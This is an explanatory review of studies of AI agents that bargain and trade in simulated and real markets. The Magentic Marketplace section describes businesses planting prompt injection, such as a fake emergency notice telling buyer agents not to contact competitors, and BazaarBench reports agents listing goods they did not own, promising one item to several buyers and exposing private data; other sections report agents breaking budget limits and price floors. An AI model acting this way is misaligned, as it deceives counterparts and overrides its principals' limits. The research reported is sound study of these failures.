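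In both markets, Claude agents dealt with each other. One agent in Project Deal said it was buying 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Agents built by the same developer may share habits, such as splitting the difference, that make agreement easy. The results therefore can't show what happens when Claude meets another developer's agent, or one that a company has designed to get as much as possible out of visitors. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially adversarial, and it expects that commercial agents might face prompt injection and attempts to extract private information.

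Later research gives some reason for caution. In tests with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved sharing something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Users who share a food order want a joint result, so one agent can reasonably work for all of them. Selling a bike is different, because a single agent that represented both Celine and Rowan would have to decide whose side to take on the price. Book swapping falls in between, and a shared agent might suit it well.

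Nobody in Project Deal haggled for themselves, which is the most important gap for anyone deciding whether to use agents. The experiment shows that agents can complete trades and that Opus gets better terms than Haiku, but not that either does better than people bargaining in person. If Celine had approached Rowan herself, she might have got $80 for the bike, or sold it for $20 because she felt awkward asking for more. Without agents, she might also never have found out that Rowan wanted one, in which case their main benefit was introducing the two. A fair test would randomly assign some employees to agents, some to bargaining in person and some to a noticeboard with fixed prices, then compare what they gained and how much time they spent. The noticeboard would separate the benefit of finding a buyer from the benefit of having an agent negotiate.

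## Bargaining between agents, and between agents and human suppliers

Project Deal did not settle whether agents bargain better than people. Other researchers have run much larger trials with imaginary deals, and Walmart uses software to negotiate real deals with human suppliers. A negotiator can do well in two ways, and separating them makes the results easier to compare.

### Creating value and claiming it

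*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) uses a bargaining task about a 2020 Toyota Camry. If the talks fail, the seller can trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer can get one from a dealer for $22,000. The gap between these outside options is a surplus of $4,000. At a price of $19,500, the seller gains $1,500 of it and the buyer $2,500. Haggling over the price, which negotiation researchers call claiming value, only changes this split, as with Celine's folding bike.

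Suppose the seller also owns winter tyres that fit the car. She could sell them for $100, but a set would cost the buyer $500 elsewhere. Including them raises the surplus to $4,400. At a price of $19,800, the seller gains $1,700 and the buyer $2,700, each $200 more than before. Creating value this way depends on someone finding out that the buyer needs tyres.

If the talks fail, there is no surplus to share. A tough negotiator who wins $3,000 of the original $4,000 but reaches a deal only half the time averages $1,500. One who settles for $2,000 and reaches a deal nine times out of ten averages $1,800.

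### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) describes a competition in which about 280 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for bargaining agents. Entrants first practised on a simple task, the sale of a used lamp, where they could watch two of their own agents haggle and then revise the instructions. A preliminary tournament over a used table let them see how well their agents handled a new item. They then had five days to practise again, with a rental contract added, before submitting a final version that had to work in any role.

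Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told the model to ignore anything it had learned about negotiation and follow the entrant's advice, so differences in results came mainly from that advice.

In the final, 197 agents bargained over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Each agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role, for a total of 38,612 negotiations per exercise. The preliminary round and the final together included just over 180,000 negotiations. The chair exercise covered only price, so agents could only claim value. The two contracts covered several issues, so agents could also create value by conceding on issues that mattered less to them.

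Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). Instructions could score high on both. Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how each trait related to an agent's results:

result = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

Here b and c measure how much the result changes with each trait when the other stays the same.

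Warm agents reached deals more often than cold agents and did better on average in all three exercises. Their advantage came from avoiding failed talks, since they earned fewer points than cold agents from the contracts they did agree on. Dominant agents got better terms but reached fewer deals. Their better prices more than made up for the lost deals in the chair negotiation, but dominance brought no clear overall gain in the contract exercises.

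Agents reached a deal in 68% of negotiations over the chair and 63% of those over the rental contract. The average gain from the chair was $27.64 with failures counted as zero, or about $41 per completed deal. An agent that raised its success rate from 68% to 78% could therefore accept about $5 less per completed deal and keep the same average gain.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all, but also to use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at both.

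Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. Entrants drew the opposite lesson from the preliminary results and made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes a cleaner test, which would change only the warmth of otherwise identical instructions. The competition also had no repeat dealings. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

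The agents all used the same model, but their average gains from the chair ranged from $9.80 to $49.13. Project Deal found no clear benefit from instructions to bargain hard, but its participants only described their preferences in a short interview. The MIT entrants wrote whole strategies and could test them, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

Some agents got their counterparts to disclose private information, such as the worst terms they would accept. One of these agents was among the best in the competition at claiming value, but its counterparts' satisfaction ratings were among the lowest, which hurt its overall ranking. A real market may have no such penalty, and the agent's principal would keep the money. A company can protect itself by leaving the worst price it would accept out of its agent's instructions and having separate software accept or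 reject each offer.

### Weaker agents and broken budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) kept the instructions the same and varied the model, the reverse of the MIT competition. Its agents haggled over 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes). Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Buyers had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, no acceptable deal existed and the agents should have walked away. Nine models played both roles against each other and themselves, for up to 30 rounds.

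Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of using a weaker agent by pairing DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. When R1 was on both sides, buyers got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. A GPT-3.5 buyer got only 3.0% off from an R1 seller, while an R1 buyer got 17.4% off from a GPT-3.5 seller. In money terms, weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than when R1 was on both sides, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less.

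Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes the 14% as lost profit, but Zhu and colleagues calculated it from sale prices, so the loss of profit would be larger. If an item's wholesale cost is 80% of its usual sale price, a 14% lower price cuts the seller's profit by 70%. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, and expensive homes must have affected it far more than phones did.

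Agents also broke the limits in their instructions. Buyer agents went over budget in 0.4% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% with R1 and 11.8% with the smaller Qwen model. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. Seller agents accepted prices below cost in up to 7.9% of cases.

Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend, and the seller then asked for more than the retail price and got it. Buyers with the largest budgets also got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest budgets did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents bargain less hard when they have money to spare. But part of the gap may arise because a buyer with little money can't buy anything without a large discount.

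Ordinary software can check a price against a budget before payment, so there is no need to rely on the model for that. A rule that detects lazy bargaining is harder to write. These results are early, and several of the models were already old in 2025.

### A harder test with newer models

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a supply contract. A manufacturer makes goods for $30 each and a shop sells them for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the manufacturer knows only that both levels are equally likely.

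The order quantity determines the total surplus, and the payment only divides it between the shop and the supplier. If demand is high, the expected surplus is about $2,160 for an order of 80 units, compared with about $1,795 for an order of 60.

The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of these and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a benchmark of 1.25.

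The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which two ideal bargainers each make their best move given how the other will respond, and update their beliefs when an offer reveals something. If the shop goes first, its offer reveals its demand, and the manufacturer accepts in round one. If the manufacturer goes first, a shop with high demand accepts the offer at once. A shop with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the manufacturer accepts in round two. Bargaining therefore takes an average of 1 round when the shop starts and 1.5 when the manufacturer starts, or 1.25 overall.

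Delay shrinks the gains in this game. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, $100 agreed one round later is worth $90. After this adjustment, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible surplus and the ideal bargainers kept 96.4%. Liang and Xu treat the discount as a stress test, because a round between agents takes seconds in practice. The delay would matter if a person had to approve every offer. Otherwise, a few extra rounds seem worth taking to find better terms. The most capable group of models took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the surplus before the adjustment, while the least capable took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%.

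The results partly confirm the earlier warning about broken limits. The least capable group accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, even though the instructions told agents to refuse them. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the top group never did, though there were three such contracts in 1,440 negotiations between top models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini had the worst record, at 36.2%, although it had kept to its budget better than any other model in the consumer study. Comparing a price with a budget is easy, but the shop's agent had to estimate how much it would sell, so an agent that keeps to simple limits may still break one that requires a calculation.

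### Who got the surplus

Ideal bargainers divide the surplus largely according to patience, because the side that loses more from waiting will accept less to finish sooner. In the benchmark, an impatient shop gets about 13% of the surplus against a patient manufacturer, and a patient shop gets about 91% against an impatient one. When agents bargained, the impatient shop got 40% and the patient shop got 71%, much closer to an even split.

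Liang and Xu suggest that a company could benefit from choosing how patiently its agent bargains, regardless of what delay costs the company. In their experiment, though, both agents knew each other's patience from the start. A real counterpart would have little reason to believe an agent's claim to be patient.

The choice of model also mattered. When each model bargained with itself, the shop got 38% of the surplus with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. These were the average shares when the three met each other:

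| Model | Share as the shop | Share as the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | About 60% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max was good at creating value, capturing 98.7% of the possible surplus when it bargained with itself, but it was bad at claiming value as a seller. Between two OpenAI models, the more capable one got the larger share in either role, much as Opus got better prices than Haiku in Project Deal. Among models from different developers, general ability poorly predicted how much a model would win. A company choosing an agent should therefore test it in the role it will play, against the models it is likely to meet.

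### Walmart and its human suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% had signed standard terms that were often not negotiable, because hiring more buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart therefore tried Pactum's chatbot, which bargains by text with a person at the supplier.

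The pilot covered things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, reports on its website that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. It saved Walmart 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. Suppliers also agreed to wait longer for payment, although accounts differ on whether the average wait rose to 35 days or by 35 days. Walmart later used the tool for transport rates and some goods for resale. Packative, a vendor's blog, gives more recent figures of 68% agreement and savings of about 3% across more than 2,000 suppliers, but this is weaker, second-hand evidence.

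The buyer sets the software's limits in advance. Pactum's *Capture savings* lists rules, thresholds and conditions for handing a decision back to a person. Limits can differ by region or type of product, and the buyer's staff handle anything outside them. Companies differ in how much they let the software settle alone. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's AI agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement.

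The pilot figures come from a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article by Van Hoek, DeWitt, Lacity and Johnson. Many of the later claims come from Pactum, which sells the software. Pactum reports, for example, that Honeywell has run more than 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%, and that 90% of suppliers called the experience their easiest negotiation ever. In interviews after Walmart's pilot, 83% of suppliers called the system easy to use, but the interviews included only suppliers that had reached a deal. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

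None of these figures has a control group of similar suppliers who dealt with a human buyer. Walmart may not need one for contracts that nobody would otherwise have negotiated, because a 1.5% saving is worth having even if a skilled buyer could have got 4%, provided the software costs less than the saving. The figures are much weaker evidence for replacing buyers who already negotiate.

Walmart's savings also don't show how much surplus the deals created. Suppose Walmart pays a supplier $1 million 35 days later than before. If the supplier borrows at 8% a year, the delay costs the supplier about $7,700. If Walmart's cost of funds is 4%, Walmart gains only about $3,800, so the delay leaves the two companies worse off in total. Both could still come out ahead if the supplier got something it valued in return, such as a longer contract, but the published savings measure only Walmart's gains.

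### People and agents on the same task

Nobody seems to have published a study that gives the same bargaining task, with the same goods and stakes, to pairs of people, pairs of agents, and mixed pairs. Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence from separate studies as mixed. Some studies find that bargaining works much the same way in all three kinds of pair, and others find important differences.

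In the Camry task run by Imas and colleagues, some participants haggled in person and others wrote instructions for agents that haggled for them. Both groups had the same outside options and earned bonuses based on their surplus. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's, although agents might be expected to even out differences in skill. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in the agents' results, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%. More capable models made little difference, unlike in Project Deal. The study did not pair agents with people, which Imas's slides list as the next phase.

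In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of people and groups of agents achieved about the same total surplus in the same trading game, but bargained differently. The agents made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that the human groups averaged 53.7% of the maximum possible gain. Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4%, but the games are too different for the gap to show that agents are better.

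Liang and Xu cite two supply-chain studies. In one, Kirshner and colleagues found that agents were more inclined than people to agree, which raises the total gain but may make its division less equal. In the other, Chen and Huang had human retailers bargain with AI suppliers. Many of the patterns resembled those between people, but the AI needed a stated minimum profit to behave stably. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that people adapted to the situation, while four models stuck to extreme positions regardless of their bargaining power.

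People may also treat a counterpart differently because they believe it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players kept an average of 5.37 points in agreements with a partner labelled as AI and 5.26 with one labelled as human. The difference could easily be due to chance. The averages also cover only completed deals, so they can't show what players would have earned with a different partner.

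Without mixed pairs, it is hard to tell whether an agent on the second side adds anything. Walmart got its savings with human suppliers, who could spend days thinking over an offer or asking a colleague. If suppliers used agents too, the 11 days might shrink to minutes, and small suppliers could answer far more customers. They would also risk accepting a bad contract before a person had looked at it.

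## Simulated markets with many buying and selling agents

A buyer's agent has to find the right seller before it can bargain, and in a large market finding one may be harder. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulates a market in which agents do both. Several of the researchers had also written *The Agentic Economy*, which predicted large gains for consumers once buyers and sellers used agents, so the simulation was partly a test of their own argument.

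### How Magentic Marketplace works

In the main version, 100 agents represent customers and 300 represent businesses. One set of tests uses invented Mexican restaurants, and the other uses invented building contractors.

One customer, Alice, wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent has this request and the average price of the dish, but not a list of which restaurants have live music. It searches a catalogue, which returns names and short descriptions, then messages restaurants to ask. A restaurant's agent can answer and send an order proposal that lists items and prices. Alice's agent accepts by sending a payment with the proposal's ID. The restaurants can't contact Alice first.

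Bansal and colleagues calculate how much each customer gains from a purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22 to Alice, and she gains $11 by paying the average price. A meal without live music is worth nothing to her, so she loses whatever she paid.

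Consumer welfare is the total utility from all completed purchases. It leaves out what the restaurants gain, so a lower price raises consumer welfare even when it only moves surplus from restaurants to customers.

### Perfect and realistic search

With perfect search, each customer's agent received the three best matches and only had to ask questions and choose. With realistic search, it had to write its own query and go through the results ten at a time. The catalogue matched queries to menus, so the agent still had to ask about amenities.

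Under realistic search, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did better than a method that picked any restaurant with the right menu and one that picked the cheapest of these. Asking about amenities was therefore worthwhile. As a group, the models did not beat a third method, which picked at random from the restaurants with both the right menu and the right amenities.

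With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the best possible result. Microsoft's web summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, also puts GPT-5 and both Claude models near it. Among the open models, GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o with the restaurants, but Qwen3-14b did badly under both kinds of search and sometimes stopped before paying.

The best possible result is the cheapest restaurant that meets all the requirements. If restaurants kept their menus, amenities and prices up to date in a database, two filters and a sort by price would find it. The experiment therefore supports having agents talk to each other only where nobody has collected that information, or where the request is too unusual for a database to cover.

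### Why more options made things worse

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, welfare fell for all five models in this test, even though agents can read far more results than people and should benefit from longer lists. The highest possible total welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
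| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

These totals are approximate. In its text, Microsoft gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better on its normal settings.

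Sonnet 4 often contacted restaurants that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini exchanged more than 100 messages per customer but did worse than when its list had three results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive before the good ones. The agents mostly didn't wait and compare offers; if they had, the early unsuitable offers would have done little harm.

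### The advantage of the first offer

Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal it received 93.3% of the time and the third 6.7% of the time. Gemini accepted the first proposal 86.7% of the time, and GPT-4o always did. Bansal and colleagues conclude that replying first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The least biased result was GPT-4.1's with contractors, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage.

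The ratios are rough, since the percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each rests on only about 15 purchases. The test also seems to have used three identical businesses, in which case the customer lost nothing by accepting the first offer. The test is good evidence that agents don't wait for other offers, but it doesn't measure how much they lose as a result.

The possible loss is easy to work out for Alice. Three restaurants send her agent offers for the flautas:

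| Restaurant | Reply time | Price | Alice's gain if the meal fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | $13 | $9 |
| B | 5 seconds | $11 | $11 |
| C | 20 seconds | $9 | $13 |

If all three restaurants have outdoor seating and live music, taking the first offer costs Alice $4, which restaurant A gains through its higher price. If restaurant A has no live music, taking its offer makes her lose $13 instead of gaining $13, a difference of $26.

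Waiting 20 seconds would have avoided both losses. A marketplace could enforce a wait by holding all proposals for a minute and delivering them together in random order. The wait would be much like the bidding deadline in Smith's Contract Net. Restaurants would then gain nothing from replying within a second, and the rule would work regardless of which model the customer's agent used.

### Attempts to manipulate the buyer

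Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented thousands of happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two versions used prompt injection, including a fake emergency notice with instructions for agents not to contact competitors.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. Gemini resisted most of them but was partly vulnerable to the fake emergency. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b were very vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models. The sources conflict on GPT-4.1. The paper lists it among the resistant models, but a caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

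Customers can choose a model that resists fake awards, but honest restaurants have no control over that choice. If even a third of the agents in a market fall for fake awards, these restaurants will lose sales to competitors that invent them, so checking awards is partly the marketplace's responsibility.

### Newer models and the limits of simulation

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. The closest substitute is Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a later test in which agents arrange meetings and negotiate purchases for a user. Leading models usually finished the task but often accepted poor deals. Microsoft found that explicit instructions to act in the user's interest helped but weren't enough.

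Sellers' descriptions also remain a problem. *Toolflation* (2026) uses newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a market where agents choose between equally priced software tools. The buyers see only the tools' descriptions, in random order. The paper reports that the sellers' agents distort the market through what they write, without being told to.

A simulation can also mislead the people who run it. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, examined their own simulated hotel market, where agents negotiated over extras such as breakfast and a quiet room. They had tested two rules that were meant to protect guests. One blocked questions about a guest's budget, and the other stopped hotels from forcing extras into the basic package. In the first version, the rules raised welfare with all three sizes of model. However, hotels under the rules also used a better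 form for their offers. When every hotel used the same form and every guest chose in the same way, the changes in welfare were:

| Size of model (parameters) | First version | Same form and choice method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Of the corrected results, only the negative one was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a very small further test, telling the hotel's agent to push harder for profit lowered its average profit from 57.5 to 33.8. These models were small and old, but the same cautions apply to Magentic Marketplace. An agent told to represent a business may not pursue profit as a real business would, and small details of the market's design can change the result. The findings are more useful for discovering how agents fail than for predicting how much customers would gain.

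### BazaarBench: a market with a memory

In Magentic Marketplace, the experiment ends after each customer makes a purchase. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market that keeps going, so an agent can sell something it bought last week or promise one item to two buyers. The software records each item's owner and condition, so it can check what agents tell each other.

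The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days. Each had 100 agents, all using the same model, and goods from a public sample of eBay listings. They then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran it for seven more days with 20 of the agents given different instructions, a different model, or both. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4, its smaller "mini" version, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in all three markets under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure and instructions to exploit other traders, for 45 runs in total.

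The ordinary instructions told agents to list only things they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. These are the failures under those instructions, added up over the five models:

| Failure | Attempts | Carried through |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 2 |
| Listing an item the seller doesn't own | 34 | 7 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 58 |
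| Confirming a deal before inspection or delivery | 188 | 88 |
| Exposing personal details or moving off the platform | 1,011 | 269 |
| Making false claims about reputation | 26 | 0 |

The privacy figure is less alarming than it looks because it includes every photo an agent sent without switching on privacy protection. Double promises were much rarer and usually went through. One GPT-5.5 seller with a single tablet promised it to two buyers, and a person reading only one of the conversations might have seen nothing wrong.

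### Completed sales that were not safe

The platform counted a sale as complete when both agents confirmed it. Under ordinary instructions, they confirmed 86% of agreed deals. Wang and colleagues then checked the records, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would refuse it if it was missing or worse than described. That reduced the figure to 70%.

In 27% of all agreed deals, the sale counted as complete even though one of the tested agents had committed at least one of the six failures. That is nearly two in five of the completed sales. Not all of those buyers were necessarily cheated, since the failure could have been a careless photo or an early confirmation. But a company that measured its agents by completed sales would count all of these sales as successes.

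Deadline pressure raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921 and the number of attempted double promises from 71 to 107. Most of the increase in attempts came from the extra trading, because the rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 per 100 deals. But every model made more attempts, although the new instructions contained no request to break the rules.

Instructions to exploit others affected the models very differently. The share of sellers' deals that the platform recorded as complete even though the item was missing or overstated rose from 14% to 55% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13% to 16% for GPT-5.5. Across all five models, average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly from goods the sellers had never held. If buyers inspected items and refused bad ones, average earnings would rise only from $17.65 to $18.18.

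BazaarBench has no human traders for comparison, and people on classified sites also promise the same item to more than one buyer. Its market makes this easy because accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item. A platform could prevent most double promises by reserving an item as soon as its seller accepts an offer, and it could hold the payment until the buyer has inspected the item. Neither measure depends on the agents being honest or on a person reading their messages.

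### Strategy-proofness

A platform can replace haggling with a fixed rule that determines who gets what from the preferences participants report. The rule is strategy-proof if no participant can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

The three book lovers from the discussion of Project Swap can illustrate this, with different tastes this time:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
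|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thriller | History | Cookbook |
| Ben | Thriller | History | Cookbook |
| Chloe | History | Thriller | Cookbook |

A lottery puts them in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe. One rule first tries to give everyone their first choice and uses the lottery to settle ties. Ana and Ben both want the thriller, so Ana gets it. Chloe gets the history, and Ben gets the cookbook. But if Ben falsely says the history is his first choice, he ties with Chloe, beats her in the lottery order and gets it. Lying moves him from his third choice to his second, so this rule isn't strategy-proof. Economists call the rule the Boston mechanism, after the city that once used it to assign school places.

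Under another rule, called random serial dictatorship, people choose in lottery order from what is left. Ana takes the thriller, Ben takes the history and Chloe gets the cookbook. Ben can't improve on this by lying, because his report doesn't affect his place in the order or what Ana takes before him. The same is true of Ana and Chloe, so the rule is strategy-proof. Chloe doesn't do especially well under it, but her agent has no reason to waste effort on tactics, and she doesn't lose out because another agent is a better strategist.

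### Free negotiation against five rules

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five such rules with two kinds of open negotiation. Five agents had to find partners among five others, as job seekers and companies, students and schools, or parents and nurseries. In one kind of negotiation, the software paired agents at random for each round of messages. In the other, the applicants chose whom to contact. Both lasted up to 30 rounds. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every combination 100 times.

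They looked first at stability. A match is stable if everyone prefers their partner to having none, and if no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. In a real market, a pair who preferred each other might ignore the result and make their own arrangement. Deferred acceptance is the rule designed for stability. Applicants apply to their first choice, and each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

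Deferred acceptance produced a stable match at least 86% of the time in every setting, while negotiation between random pairs did so at most 60% of the time. When applicants chose whom to contact, the rate was below 70% in most settings but reached 99% or 100% in three.

An outcome counted as efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Random serial dictatorship produced efficient outcomes at least 99% of the time, while negotiation between random pairs did so at most 46% of the time. Letting agents choose their contacts again worked well in some cases, with GPT-5.2 reaching 84% to 93% for one set of preferences.

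Agents were also more truthful than people in similar experiments. Under deferred acceptance, where applicants can't gain by lying, agents reported their true preferences about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under random serial dictatorship, agents did so 99% to 100% of the time and people 40% to 60%, though those human studies used different instructions. Under the Boston mechanism, agents often lied and often gained by it. A rule that people don't exploit, because of confusion or politeness, may therefore fail when agents use it.

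Models sometimes misreported their preferences even under strategy-proof rules, where lying can't get them a better result. Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which people point to the owner of what they want most. The rule may have been too complicated, or the model may have tried to game it even though that couldn't help. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful under several rules when the task was about jobs instead of schools, although the underlying problem was the same. Platforms should therefore test how they explain a rule as well as the rule itself.

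The experiment was small and, unlike the agents in Project Swap, every agent knew its principal's exact preferences. A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to lie, but it can't correct an honest agent that has misunderstood what its principal wants.

Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof only for the applicants. Hoshino and colleagues explain that no matching rule can be both stable and strategy-proof for everyone. If companies use agents too, those agents may still gain by misreporting their preferences.

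### When a rule should replace conversation

A fixed rule works best when everyone already knows what is available and can express what they want as a ranking or a price. If 20 assistants want the last five quiet rooms in a hotel, they have little to discuss, and haggling would mostly reward the fastest or most stubborn agent. Letting them choose in a random order or holding an auction would assign the rooms in seconds. The choice between these depends on whether the hotel wants the rooms to go to the guests who will pay most.

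A simple auction that everyone understands may be good enough, even if it isn't strategy-proof, when several agents can do the job about equally well. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so agents have a reason to bid less than a job is worth to them. An agent that values a job at $10 might bid $6 and lose to one that values it at $7 and bids $6.50, which wastes $3 of value. But *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) finds that in simulated markets the losses are often far smaller than the theoretical worst case, because close competition keeps bids high.

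More elaborate allocation rules need checking each time they are used, because the conditions they depend on may not hold. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a rule that divided ten scarce pairs of headphones between shopping agents. It achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total value in one market, but the conditions it needs held in only 22 of 100 randomly generated markets. A platform that uses such a rule needs another method for markets where those conditions don't hold.

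Conversation is more useful before the rule applies. Alice's agent had to ask about live music because the catalogue didn't list it. Agents can talk to find out what is on offer and put it into a form that software can compare. In the same purchase, the platform can then collect the offers until a deadline, check them against the buyer's requirements and reserve the item for whoever gets it.

Someone has to run the rule, and both sides have to accept the result. A company that owns the marketplace could favour its own products in the ranking or sell places in the queue. Participants can check whether the company followed a published rule much more easily than they can check several hundred private negotiations, but only if it lets them see a record of the reports and the lottery order.

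## Collusion, conflict and runaway exchanges among groups of agents

The matching rules and auctions in the previous section work best when the agents using them act independently. If the agents of all the hotels in a town settle on the same high price, even a perfect search won't save the traveller any money. Agents that share a server or a budget can also interfere with each other, even if they don't trade. Testing each agent alone may not reveal these problems.

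### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Should they cooperate? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Their actions don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different, but partly overlapping | Yes | Some could have done better without anyone doing worse |
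| Collusion | Usually competing | No | They cooperate at somebody else's expense |

In one demonstration of miscoordination, two driving models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Ordinary models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one model had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40, even though either rule works if everyone follows it.

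Conflict includes overusing something shared as well as fighting. An assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one helps its principal but makes things worse for everyone else. In a test that Hammond and colleagues cite, language models managed a shared fishing lake, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models avoided a collapse only 54% of the time.

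One example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted automatic pricing software from 2017. The software was much simpler than a language model. Profit margins rose by 9% in areas with more than one station, and by 28% where there were exactly two.

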